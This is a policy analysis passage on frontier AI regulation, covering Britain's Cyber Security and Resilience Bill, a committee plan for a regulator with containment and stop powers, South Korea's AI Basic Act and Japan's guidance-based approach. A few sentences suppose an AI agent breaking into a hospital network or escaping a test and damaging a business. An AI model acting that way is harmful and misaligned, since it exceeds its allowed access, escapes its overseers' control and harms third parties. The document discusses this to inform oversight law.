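Narayan's case weakened in September, when Britain went 17 days without the access he had based it on. That month the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed giving ministers an emergency power to order the shutdown of a malfunctioning model. The government refused. "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", a spokesperson said in LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026), and blocking a model in Britain would not stop people elsewhere from developing or misusing it.

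A more drastic proposal came from Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights. His private member's bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, would ban superintelligent AI, which it defines as AI capable of seriously damaging national security by defeating the authorities responsible for it. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* said the bill was unlikely to make much progress without government support. Breese (2026) reported on 8 October, in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, that ministers were still struggling to agree how far any rules should go and which risks they should address.

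### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Four days later Narayan promised in a speech at Imperial College London to "legislate wherever necessary". He wanted to use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament, to help with AI. The bill tightens security rules for providers of essential services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, and requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Infosecurity Magazine reported that amendments would cover identifying and reporting serious AI incidents and near misses, and making sure that someone could properly review them.

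The government's commitment was less firm than that report suggests. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the effects of AI, said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that ministers had promised only to consider or explore these steps. She found "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She warned that even a reporting duty might apply only to the operators of essential services that fall victim to an incident.

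Who has to report an incident makes a large difference to what the government learns. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network. The hospital can report the intrusion, but it may not know that an agent was responsible, which company's model it ran on, or what instructions it had. The developer may have records of all three. The hospital would also never learn of a near miss inside the developer's own laboratory. Requiring victims to report would therefore inform the government of attacks in Britain, while requiring developers to report could alert it to faults in a model before they cause harm there.

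The bill was in the House of Lords at the time of the speech and had not become law by 1 December, when 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* promised to pass it. The statement named one amendment that the government would table, a commitment to review whether the rules should cover government services. It did not mention a reporting duty for AI developers. As it stands, the bill could bind a developer that ran a data centre in Britain, but only as the owner of computers that others might attack.

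### *Guardrails for growth*

On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, the renamed committee that had questioned Narayan in July, published a much more ambitious plan, *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee identified ten gaps in British law and asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Four of the gaps concern safety practice most directly, and the others include incident reporting, liability and protection for whistleblowers.

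- **Model access.** AISI has no statutory right to examine a model. The committee wants developers of designated high-risk systems to give independent evaluators meaningful access.
- **Internal use.** A developer may train a model and put it to work among its own staff without outside controls. The committee wants safeguards to apply during development, including enforceable containment, so that an agent under test cannot reach the outside world.
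- **Evidence before release.** Companies judge their models against thresholds they set for themselves, and these differ. The committee wants a safety assessment that independent experts scrutinise before a high-risk system goes into service, and a fresh one after any material change to its abilities, safeguards or use.
- **Power to stop.** Nobody can order a developer to halt. The committee wants a regulator that can.

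This regulator would be separate from AISI. According to a summary by SCL, the Society for Computers and Law, it could require independent verification of a company's safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit a launch, and suspend a service whose risks the company could not control. Ministers, answerable to Parliament, would decide how much risk the country should accept. AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the ministers' decision.

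The committee's inquiry also heard what companies say they would do without a law. Tom Duff Gordon, OpenAI's head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told the MPs that his company would urgently check a warning from British intelligence or AISI, and could halt the training or launch of a model it controlled. Lord Booth-Smith, for Anthropic, said it would withdraw a model if one of those bodies produced convincing evidence of danger. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that both men said their companies do not always control a model that runs on another firm's computers. Under these promises the company would decide whether the evidence was convincing, while the committee's bill would give that decision to a public authority.

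Burnham answered part of the report on 30 November, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of Commons committees. He called for human control of AI systems, openness from developers about risks and incidents, independent checks on how developers manage those risks, and AI that serves the public good. He said the evaluators might work inside the laboratories. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, told him that the principles echoed its report, then asked whether the companies would accept them. According to *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister replied that he had been speaking to the companies and that some people in the industry now believed governments had to intervene.

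Burnham put the principles forward for an international agreement, which he hopes to conclude when Britain hosts the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. In the meantime he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help. Downing Street's statement did not commit the government to the committee's bill or its regulator. The committee, which supports an international convention, had warned against this order of events, saying that negotiations must not delay safeguards at home. Governments normally reply formally to a select committee within two months, so a reply should come by mid-January 2027.

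### Whom a British law could reach

The committee admits that firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". These firms have their headquarters and most of their training computers outside Britain, but Britain still has some power over several of them. How much depends on the company and on what the regulator orders.

Google is the developer most exposed to British regulation. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so British courts and officials can reach its leaders, its offices and many of its researchers. Parliament could also make senior managers personally liable for withholding information, as it did in the Online Safety Act. Narayan's remark that none of the developers is in Britain understates this power. For example, a British order could forbid a researcher in London to direct a training run on computers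 in Iowa.

But Google could respond by moving the work. Its parent company is American, and a project led from London this year could be led from California next year. Moving would take time, and some researchers would resign rather than emigrate. Google would probably not move to avoid a modest duty, such as providing documents or running a test, but it might move to avoid a ban on training.

OpenAI and Anthropic also employ researchers in London, but their headquarters are in San Francisco. A regulator could question the London staff, obtain the records they hold and serve papers on them. It could not expect them to produce a model's weights if only colleagues in California had access, and an order to stop training would stop only the work done in Britain.

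Britain can put pressure on a wider group of developers, including Meta and xAI, through their sales there, because a developer can have British customers without employing anyone in the country. Parliament could make testing a condition of offering a model in Britain and enforce it with fines or blocking orders. Suppose the invented company from the earlier example makes a profit of 200 million dollars a year in Britain and 5 billion elsewhere. It would hand over a model for tests at a cost of 5 million rather than lose the British market. If the regulator wanted another month of tests before launch, postponing the launch worldwide could cost the company, say, half a month's profit elsewhere, about 208 million. Postponing it only in Britain would cost at most one month's British profit, about 17 million, so the company would delay the British launch and launch on time everywhere else.

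A condition on sales could therefore secure access to the model, but it would do much less to hold back a dangerous release, since people in other countries would get the model anyway. It would not cover a model that the company used only internally, and it would not have forced Anthropic to hand over Mythos 5.1, which was not offered in Britain. To reach such models, a law would have to be tied to something other than sales, such as the company's British staff.

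Ministries could refuse to buy from any developer that did not submit its models to AISI, a milder measure than compulsory testing that may not need a new act. This would matter to Google and OpenAI, which have both discussed public-sector work with the government, but less to a company that sold little to the British state. A ministry that excluded the best model for finding and fixing weaknesses in its systems would also be less secure. Government pilot projects have used frontier AI to find and help fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in the government's own systems.

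Britain may have no leverage over developers of open-weight models in China. A British order can't recall weights that a company has already published. It can apply to a British business that runs such a model as a service, or a data centre that hosts it, but it can't stop the developer from publishing. The same would be true of a US company that released open weights, except that one with British sales or staff would have something to lose if it ignored a British rule before publishing.

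The committee's four demands therefore differ in how enforceable they are. Britain could probably make the US companies provide access and evidence, because complying would cost them little compared with the value of the British market. It could enforce controls on internal use to some extent against Google DeepMind, but much less against the others. A pause on training would depend almost entirely on the company's agreement, even if the law required it. Britain would have more power over the developers if they trained or ran more of their models in Britain, but Narayan told MPs that the United States had three-quarters of the world's data centre capacity and that Britain "barely features on the table".

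### Would compulsion cost AISI its early access?

The case for statutory powers starts with the fact that AISI can advise developers after a test but cannot compel them to act, as Ritchie points out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. The committee adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the government and the company assess a model differently. A law could set a minimum testing period, which would address Maynard's complaint about compressed testing. It would also protect companies that cooperate from a competitor that skipped the tests to launch sooner. Such a law would place little extra burden on OpenAI and Anthropic if they meant what they told the MPs.

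Opponents fear that AISI would lose the generous access that companies now give it voluntarily. If AISI's findings could lead to a fine or a ban, company lawyers would have reason to check every document before sharing it. A company could also supply the final product shortly before launch, as the law required, but stop sharing unfinished versions, when problems are easiest to fix. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* therefore proposed making AISI an independent technical body with no regulatory role.

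The committee's proposal for a separate regulator only partly answers this objection. If AISI passed its findings to the regulator, developers would have almost as much reason to be guarded as if AISI issued the fines. If AISI kept them confidential, the regulator would have to repeat the tests or rely on the company's own evidence. Parliament could compromise by letting AISI help companies fix faults in confidence during development and requiring it to report only dangers that remained at launch. Companies would still have to trust that this confidentiality would survive a serious accident, when ministers would want all of AISI's findings.

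AISI lost access in September although no law compelled testing, which counts against the simplest version of the opponents' argument. But a British statute would have put companies in a worse position when the White House asked them to withhold their models. Each would have had to choose between defying a British order and resisting US pressure, weighing its British business against its relations with its home government, and few would have chosen Britain.

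It is less clear that companies would leave or retaliate just because Parliament passed a law. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published principles for AI legislation that included testing, auditing and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. He might still object to a particular British rule, but a company that asks for testing by law will find it awkward to punish a government for requiring it. The details of a statute are the bigger risk to AISI's early access. Companies would have little reason to withdraw their informal help over a short duty to provide a model and answer questions, but they would have good reason to do so if a launch could be banned on AISI's word.

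## Legal duties on foreign companies: South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea already has the kind of law that British committees were still asking for in late 2026. Its National Assembly passed the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust (the AI Basic Act) in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communication technology) enforces the Act, and a presidential Enforcement Decree specifies thresholds and procedures.

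Much of the Act promotes the AI industry. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's official English list of the articles (2026) includes a long chapter on research, start-ups, skilled workers and data centres. Articles 31 to 36 contain the duties that concern a frontier developer.

### Acts outside Korea

Under Article 4, the Act applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. 이 (2026), a lawyer at the Korean firm Hwawoo, explains in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?* that the Act covers a foreign company that offers its service through a Korean-language interface or earns money from Korean users, even if its servers and offices are outside Korea. The US law firm Cooley notes an exception for AI used for national security.

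The clause's wording is broad enough to cover a US company whose AI agent escaped from a test and damaged a Korean business. But the duties fall only on companies that develop AI and provide it, and on companies that build products or services with it, according to the Korean law firm Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026). A developer that has not offered a model to anyone in Korea can therefore argue that it has no duties for that model yet, however dangerous the model is.

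At a parliamentary audit on 23 October 2026, an opposition member asked the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, about Anthropic's Mythos, and Bae admitted that Korea had no access to the model (이, 2026, *종일 프런티어AI 공방…배경훈 "국가적인 전략자산 차원, 반드시 확보"*, Newspim). None of the duties in Articles 31 to 36 would oblige Anthropic to give Korea access. Britain's AISI had tested Mythos models before release without any law requiring it.

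### Labels for generative AI

Article 31 requires a company that offers generative AI to tell users in advance that the product runs on AI, and to mark its output as AI-generated. The notice can go in the terms of service, in a contract or on the screen. For ordinary output, the company may use either a visible label or a watermark that only a machine can read. Deepfakes must carry a label that people can clearly recognise. Neither duty applies in full where the use of AI is obvious, or where a company uses the AI only for internal business.

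The US Commerce Department's International Trade Administration explains the official guidance to American companies in *South Korea AI Basic Act*. A logo, pop-up or on-screen notice may be enough to label AI output inside a chatbot or game, while a video that users can download and share should carry a clearer mark. For audio, a company can put a spoken notice at the start or add an inaudible watermark, according to a Seoul Shinmun Q&A by 민, 곽 and 조 (2026), *‘AI 워터마크’ 사업자에만 의무… 과태료 처분 1년 이상 유예*. Film studios, cartoonists and YouTubers who use AI as a tool count as users and do not have to label their work under the Act.

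All of this concerns conduct in the local market, although hidden watermarks may spread further than visible labels. The hypothetical company kept its image label local because customers elsewhere disliked it, but they would not notice a hidden watermark, so the company might as well add one to everyone's images. Even then, the model's capabilities and safeguards would stay the same.

### Duties for high-impact uses

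Articles 33 to 35 cover AI that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in certain fields. The *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, in the English translation published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists ten fields, including energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear facilities, transport, school assessment, police use of biometric data, and decisions about jobs and loans. The government can add others by decree.

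Before launching a product, a company must check whether it falls into one of these fields, and it can ask the ministry to decide. If the product falls into one, the company must have a risk management plan, a way to explain results, user protections and human supervision. The company must also keep records for five years and publish the main points, leaving out trade secrets. According to Cooley, the explanation must include a summary of the training data.

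The high-impact duties depend on how a model is used. If a Korean bank screens loan applications with Claude, the bank decides who reviews a rejected application and how a customer can challenge it, and Anthropic can help by sending documents about the model. Neither company needs to retrain the model. These duties therefore also mostly govern conduct in the Korean market, although a developer may end up writing a description of its training data that it would not otherwise have written.

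The Act also encourages companies to assess in advance how a high-impact product could affect people's rights. Public bodies must give priority to products that have had such an assessment. Companies that want Korean government contracts therefore have a reason to do the assessment, though the Act does not penalise those that skip it.

### Safety duties for the largest models

Article 32 requires a company whose model meets the threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life cycle, set up a system for managing them, and send the results to the ministry. Because the life cycle starts before release, this is the only layer of duties that deals directly with safety practice.

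The first part of the threshold is 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs in training. This is ten times the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. Running continuously, 10,000 chips that each performed 10^15 operations per second would take about 116 days to reach it. The count is cumulative, so further training after the main run adds to it.

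The decree adds two conditions to the one on the amount of computation. The model must use the most advanced AI technology, and it must be likely to have a broad and significant impact on fundamental rights. Shin & Kim and the International Trade Administration both list all three conditions. Cooley's summary, which relies on the ministry's notice of the draft decree, mentions only the amount of computation.

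The extra conditions make the duty easier to avoid. Unlike computation, which can be measured, whether a model is among the "most advanced" is a judgement that changes with each release. A model that was at the frontier a year ago might drop out of the category while millions of Koreans still use it. The rights condition could also cause disputes over the dangers that worry AISI most. A model that can break into company networks may put lives at risk, but its developer could argue that any effect on fundamental rights would come from the criminals who misuse it.

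Neither Shin & Kim nor the International Trade Administration names a model that meets all three conditions. Developers rarely publish how much computation they used, so the ministry would often have to ask them or rely on outside estimates.

The effect of Article 32 would depend on the developer. The leading US companies already test their models for dangerous abilities and publish system cards, and most promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. A company that writes a safety report for the EU could reuse much of it in South Korea, but it would be newly required by law to report to the Korean government. A developer that tested little would have to do more, at least on paper. But according to Shin & Kim, the Act does not require the ministry's approval before release, define an unacceptable level of risk or require the company to hand over the model.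 A developer could comply even if it reported a serious risk and described a weak remedy.

### The July 2026 amendments

The Assembly amended the Act before it took effect. Part of the amendment applied from January 2026, and the ministry scheduled the rest for 21 July, together with changes to the decree. The draft changes concern the spread of AI and support for the industry, according to Shin & Kim's summary, *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). Public bodies must give preference to AI products when they buy goods and services. The government can help jobseekers, older people, farmers and others pay for AI services, and universities and companies can set up AI research institutes with state support.

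The summary lists no new safety duties. The public purchasing rule could interest US developers because an industry association or the ministry will confirm which products qualify. However, the association confirms only that a product uses AI, not that it is safe.

### The domestic representative

Under Article 36, a company without an address or place of business in Korea must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any one of three thresholds:

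- its total revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won;
- its revenue from AI services in the previous year was at least 10 billion won;
- its AI services had an average of at least one million users a day in Korea during the last three months of the previous year.

A company that has paid a fine for ignoring a ministry order must also appoint a domestic representative, whatever its size. The revenue thresholds are not limited to sales in Korea, so a large company with a small Korean business can meet them. Exchange rates matter for companies near a threshold, as the lawyer 이 points out. The International Trade Administration put 1 trillion won at 662 million dollars, while a Korean newspaper put it at 751 million in November 2026.

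Many US developers have subsidiaries in Korea. A ministry official told 이 (2026), for the ZDNet Korea report *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐…정부, 해외 AI 기업과 연내 회동*, that these companies still need a representative if their foreign headquarters actually runs the service.

The representative submits the safety results for models above the computation threshold, asks the ministry to confirm whether a product is high-impact, and supports the measures that high-impact products require, including checking that the documents are accurate and up to date. It can be a person or a company and does not have to be Korean, but it must have an address in Korea and be able to deal with users and officials in Korean. The foreign company must report the representative's name and contact details to the ministry and publish them online. If the representative breaks the law in carrying out its tasks, the Act treats the breach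 as the foreign company's own.

By May 2026 only Anthropic had filed. Seulgi Son of DigitalToday reported that the company had named Anthropic Korea LLC and made a legal executive at its US headquarters responsible. On 7 August Anthropic was still the only company to have finished. Google was correcting the application it had submitted, and OpenAI had not completed its filing, according to the ZDNet Korea report. The ministry planned to meet the main foreign companies before the end of the year to ask what was delaying them and urge them to file.

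OpenAI has been quicker under another Korean law. The revised Personal Information Protection Act requires a foreign company with a Korean subsidiary to make that subsidiary its representative for privacy matters. In September 2025 the privacy regulator found that 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, had named a law firm or another outside body instead, and told them to switch to their subsidiaries by 2 April 2026. OpenAI updated its Korean privacy policy the day before the deadline.

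From 21 January 2027 the Fair Trade Commission, Korea's competition and consumer regulator, will require large foreign platforms to name a representative under the e-commerce law. The Korea Times' *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule* (2026) lists OpenAI among these platforms. Companies that fail to comply will face immediate investigations, although the regulator will also give them three months to adjust. A US developer may soon have three duties to name a representative, covering its models, its handling of personal data and its sales to consumers.

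### From complaint to fine

If a US developer offered a model above the threshold in Korea and never sent the ministry its safety results, the case would go through these steps.

1. **Complaint.** A user, a competitor or a campaign group complains, or the ministry notices the missing report itself. Officials explained at a briefing on the draft rules in September 2025 that they could skip an investigation if they already had enough evidence or if the complaint was unjustified, according to The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*.
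2. **Investigation.** The ministry asks for documents or inspects the company under Article 40. A company that refuses an inspection can face a fine of up to 30 million won.
3. **Corrective order.** If the ministry finds a breach, it can order the company to put it right. Cooley adds that the ministry can order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety.
4. **Fine.** A company that ignores the order can face a fine of up to 30 million won.

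A company can be fined without a corrective order for two breaches: failing to tell users in advance that a product uses AI, and failing to name a representative. The decree sets a flat fine of 20 million won for failing to name a representative, whether it is the company's first offence or its third.

The ministry has suspended most of this process for a grace period of at least a year, so the normal procedure cannot begin before 22 January 2027. Until then it will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as loss of life or human rights violations, and will generally not issue corrective orders or impose fines. The duties already apply, and an official reminded Son in May that the government had deferred only the punishment.

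### The price of ignoring the Act

For a company at the 1 trillion won threshold, the maximum fine of 30 million won, about 20,000 dollars, would be 0.003 percent of yearly revenue, or 16 minutes' worth. The EU's maximum of 3 percent of revenue would cost the same company 30 billion won, a thousand times more. The hypothetical developer from the first section, with yearly revenue of 30 billion dollars, would take in the maximum Korean fine in about 22 seconds.

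The fine is so small that ignoring the Act is the cheapest of the four options, even for a company that is sure to be caught. Local labels would cost the hypothetical developer $2 million, and a safety report might cost $1 million if most of the testing is already done. During the grace period, the developer would probably pay nothing for ignoring both duties.

The power to suspend a service could change this. With a yearly profit of $200 million in Korea, the developer would lose about $17 million from a month's suspension. Adding the labels would be worthwhile if the developer saw more than a 12 percent chance of such a suspension, and writing the report if it saw more than a 6 percent chance. Changing the training data for every user would cost $20 million, so it would be worthwhile only if the developer expected the suspension to last more than five weeks. The power could thus persuade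 a developer to do paperwork and make local changes, but rarely to make an expensive change to the model.

A suspension order could also be hard to enforce, because the penalty Cooley lists for violating an order is the same fine of up to 30 million won. If a developer refused to switch off its Korean service, the ministry would need some other power to have it blocked. Large companies seldom defy a government openly, especially when they have staff and business partners in the country. But the ministry would also hesitate to cut off a service used by millions of Koreans over a missing report, and the developer would know this.

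### Contracts and international law

The fine alone gave Anthropic no reason to file. A ministry official told Son that companies worry less about the penalty for a simple breach than about how complying with Korean law will affect their contracts and their position in international law. Companies were still working out details such as how much authority a representative should have.

The official did not specify these effects, but they could include claims from customers. Business contracts often require the parties to obey the law, so a Korean bank that bought a service from a developer in breach of the Act might have grounds to end the contract or claim damages, which could far exceed 30 million won. The concern about international law is more likely to be about jurisdiction. A company that has appointed a representative in Seoul will find it harder to argue later that a Korean regulator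 has no authority over its work in California. Other governments might then ask for a local representative too.

A company that feared breaking its contracts would file quickly, because naming a representative is easy, while one that feared accepting Korean authority would delay filing for as long as it could. The record to August fits the second concern better, since most of the large companies had taken more than six months over what is largely a form.

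The official's account is weak evidence for either. It comes from one unnamed person describing other people's motives, and the official's ministry has reason to say that its small fines don't matter. The ZDNet Korea report gives simpler explanations from the industry. Companies had been discussing the Act with the ministry since before it took effect, so filing did not seem urgent. Some may also have been waiting for the rules to settle. A bill introduced in May by Cho In-cheol, a member of the ruling Democratic Party, would give preference to a company's Korean subsidiary as its representative and require a constant point of contact. A government agency has also commissioned a study of how the representative system should work. A company that named a law firm today might have to replace it next year. Anthropic probably would not have to change its representative, because it has already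 chosen its subsidiary.

### What companies object to

American industry groups lobbied the ministry while it was drafting the decree. CCIA (2025), which represents technology companies, objected that the term "AI business operator" covered too many kinds of company and left it unclear which duties fell on a model's developer and which on a business that builds a service on the model. BSA, a software industry group, asked the ministry to postpone Articles 31 to 36. It also wanted the revenue threshold for appointing a representative to count only sales to Korean users, and the high-impact rules to apply to particular products rather than to the underlying models. It argued that a complaint alone should not be enough to start an investigation, and that on-site inspections should require a court's permission. The ministry kept the duties and thresholds and offered the grace period instead.

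Korean companies complained that the Act would favour foreign ones. Shortly before it took effect, 곽 (2026), in *쿠팡처럼 외국 빅테크만 빠져나갈라… AI기본법 역차별 우려*, a report in Seoul Shinmun, described fears that the ministry would apply the Act strictly to domestic companies while foreign ones found ways around it. Some expected the representative to be little more than a mailing address for the headquarters. BSA had asked for the representative to be only a contact point, with no legal responsibility for what the company does. The final rules are closer to what the Korean companies wanted, since the representative must check documents and the representative's breaches count as the company's. The Korean complaint still has force in practice, because the companies that had not named a representative by August were foreign.

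Companies and lawyers in both the United States and South Korea agree that the Act is vague. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, criticised its broad definitions and "blunt regulatory triggers". Choi Kyoungjin, a law professor at Gachon University, told Financial News (2026) that "what is worse than strict regulation is unclear regulation" and gave the definition of high-impact AI as the clearest example. The ministry opened a formal review of the Act in March 2026, weeks after it took effect (Lee, 2026, *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes*).

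At a discussion in Seoul on 16 November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won said it was still unclear who had to meet which duties, and that the Act offered too little help in deciding who is liable when an AI system acts by itself and causes an accident (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). This vagueness makes the cost of complying harder for frontier developers to predict, but it also gives them arguments against an order. To enforce Article 32, a ministry would first have to show that the model was among the most advanced and that its effects on fundamental rights were likely to be broad.

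### A regulator that wants its own frontier models

The ministry that enforces the Act is also responsible for making Korea a leading AI producer. In September 2026, as executives of US companies called for a slower pace, Bae wrote that Korea "cannot afford" to slow down. He argued that a leading country can adjust its speed, but one that is catching up and trying to create new markets is in a different position. He added that safety work had to advance alongside the technology. The Korea Times' *Korea cannot afford to slow down AI development* (2026) also reported his warning that countries without frontier models could fall behind in industry and national security.

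Bae told the October audit that Mythos had prompted the government to begin work on a Korean frontier project in April. An opposition member described a company with capital of 16 trillion won, about 5 trillion of it from the state budget and 11 trillion from private investors. Bae said the government had not decided on the structure, but he called frontier AI a national strategic asset that Korea had to obtain.

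The ministry also works with companies it regulates, including OpenAI. The two signed a memorandum in October 2025 on AI in public services, training and data centres, and in May 2026 they were discussing OpenAI's part in a cybersecurity programme. Officials who want help with GPT-5.5's hacking capabilities have little reason to start by fining OpenAI over paperwork. US government complaints about Korean digital rules give them another reason for caution. The ministry describes its approach as "minimum regulation", which developers will consider when estimating the likelihood of a fine.

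The frontier project may eventually make the regulator stricter. If a Korean company trains a model above 10^26 FLOP, it will have to file the same reports as its American competitors, and it will complain if they don't file theirs. The government could then enforce the rules against everyone or relax them for everyone. Given Bae's priorities, it seems at least as likely to relax them.

### Reports without a serious penalty

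The duty to report could still be useful, even with such a small fine. Whoever writes a company's report can ask the safety team for test results that nobody previously had to put in writing. Sending a ministry a misleading report is riskier for a company than publishing a flattering blog post, because officials can compare the report with what later goes wrong. The reports could also give the government a record of risks from companies that would not invite its testers in. If the Assembly later raised the fine, the ministry would already have the procedures and contacts it needed.

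These benefits depend on companies filing, and on officials being able to tell a careful assessment from an empty one. The Act provides for a national AI Safety Institute, which could help officials judge the assessments. It looks less certain that companies will file, after a year in which most of the large US developers were slow even to name a representative. Reports that the ministry does not publish would also put less pressure on a developer than a system card, which outside researchers can read and criticise.

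The grace period runs until at least 22 January 2027, and until it ends a developer that fails to file risks little more than another reminder. After that date the ministry could fine a company 20 million won for having no representative, or order it to submit its safety results. If the ministry extends the grace period instead, developers will have good reason to treat the reports as optional.

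## Guidance and public pledges: Japan and the Seoul commitments

South Korea has postponed its fines, while Japan's AI law of May 2025 contains none. The Japanese government relies instead on guidelines, questions and advice. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the leading US developers promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish rules for handling severe risks and follow them. Lawyers use the term soft law for guidelines, pledges and official advice like these, which carry no legal penalty.

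### How soft law works

A government that uses soft law first publishes what it expects, so that a company can't claim it didn't know. When something goes wrong, the government asks the company for information and then advises it to change. If the company refuses, the government can tell the public, and customers, business partners or investors may take their money elsewhere. A company has little reason to answer questions or accept advice if nobody would care that it refused.

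Suppose the invented developer from the first section ignores official advice. If the bad publicity costs it 5 percent of its local profit of 200 million dollars, it loses 10 million. Avoiding that loss would justify spending 2 million on a local label, but not 20 million on changing the training data. If the story also spread abroad and cost the company 1 percent of its profit elsewhere, it would lose another 50 million, and changing the model for everyone would be cheaper. Because publicity can reduce profit abroad, it can cost a company more than the local market is worth, which no fine can do for long. But the government cannot control whether a story spreads or whether customers abroad care.

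### Japan's AI Promotion Act

The Act took full effect on 1 September 2025. Its main purpose is to get Japan to use more AI. In a government survey, only 23.7 percent of Japanese companies planned to use AI proactively, compared with 39.2 percent in the United States and 48.5 percent in China, according to Transformer's *Japan's unusual approach to AI policy*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* classes the Act as a fundamental law, a type of Japanese statute that sets principles and national policy instead of detailed rules for companies. The prime minister chairs a new AI Strategic Headquarters that includes every cabinet minister.

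Article 7 contains the only direct duty on businesses, which is to cooperate with government measures. The Future of Privacy Forum describes it as a duty to "endeavor to cooperate", a common formula in Japanese law that requires only reasonable effort. But the official outline in the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025) states that businesses must cooperate. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* also treats cooperation as mandatory, and treats only another part of the article, on making active use of AI, as encouragement. Under either reading, a company that refuses to cooperate faces no fine.

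Article 16 lets the government collect information, investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice. It may also take "other necessary measures", which the Act does not define. Lawyers disagree about whether these include publicly naming a company. Chambers writes that the government may disclose relevant information, and the English outline from Japan's Cabinet Office lists "announcement" beside guidance and advice. Clifford Chance's *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026) points out that the official guidelines under the Act do not mention public naming, although Japanese media had expected it when the bill went to parliament.

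The government meant the Act to reach foreign companies. The expert panel that designed it wanted a legal basis for asking "domestic and foreign" businesses for information, as Jiji Press' *AI事業者協力へ法整備* (2024) reported. The panel also wanted legal rules only where voluntary action would not be enough. The guidelines that followed cover overseas companies that provide or use AI services in Japan, according to Clifford Chance. A US developer therefore has the same duty as a Japanese one, but it may have fewer staff, contracts and relationships in Japan to protect.

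### The Basic Plan and the guidelines

The Cabinet approved the first AI Basic Plan, which the Act requires, on 23 December 2025. TIMEWELL, a Japanese company that writes about AI policy, reports that the plan includes more than 1 trillion yen of investment and an expansion of Japan's AI Safety Institute towards 200 staff, about the size of Britain's. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* (2026) records that by April 2026 the government was revising the plan and a working group had met three times to discuss strengthening the institute. The plan places no duties on developers, but if the institute grows as planned, Japan could offer companies the kind of expertise that has persuaded them to share models with Britain's AISI.

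Businesses have two sets of guidelines to follow. The AI Strategic Headquarters issued one under the Act on 19 December 2025. It asks companies to manage risks from research to use, to be able to explain where their training data came from, and to guard against misuse, for instance with API filters. These guidelines do not define "appropriate" conduct and let each company choose measures that suit its circumstances.

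Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries introduced in 2024 and updated on 31 March 2026, are older and more detailed than the Seoul commitments. The update has 42 pages of main text and 185 of annexes, and for the first time it defines AI agents and "physical AI" such as robots and self-driving cars. A draft of the update asked companies to build systems in which people make the important decisions. For example, an AI system should get the customer's consent before selling an expensive item, according to The Japan News' *AI Agents Should Consult Humans, Say New Rules from Japanese Govt* (2026). A company can follow much of this guidance in the product it sells in Japan without changing the underlying model.

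A third document, a code adopted in August 2026, deals more directly with training. It asks developers of generative AI to publish how they collect training data and to avoid pirate websites. Under certain conditions, a developer should also tell a copyright owner whether it trained on a particular manga, song or film. The code covers foreign companies that serve Japan, and those that refuse to follow it must explain why, according to Khaliq (2026), in *Japan AI guidelines urge against intellectual property misuse*. Developers don't have to disclose trade secrets, and most treat the contents of their training data as secret, so they have an easy explanation for refusing. V (2026), in *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data*, reported that the public reaction was sceptical because the code is not binding.

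### Requests to US developers

The first prominent test was OpenAI's video generator Sora 2, which the company launched on 30 September 2025. Users soon made clips with characters from Japanese manga and anime. IGN, a games and entertainment site, reported in October that Minoru Kiuchi, the minister responsible for AI strategy, had announced a formal request to OpenAI not to infringe copyright. The digital minister, Masaaki Taira, suggested that the government could turn to the AI Promotion Act if OpenAI did not solve the problem voluntarily.

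OpenAI did change its approach, but the public timeline does not show that Japan's request caused the change. On 3 October, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised rights holders more control over the use of their characters and singled out Japan's creative work for praise. This was a week before Kiuchi's announcement, and American film studios were also objecting at the time. Japan could still have contributed, since officials may have spoken to OpenAI earlier in private. The promise also concerned only what users could generate with one product, not dangerous abilities.

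In January 2026 the government used the Act again, this time to examine sexual deepfakes (The Japan News, *Government to Investigate Sexual Deepfake Issue*, 2026). Several countries were then looking into images made with xAI's Grok.

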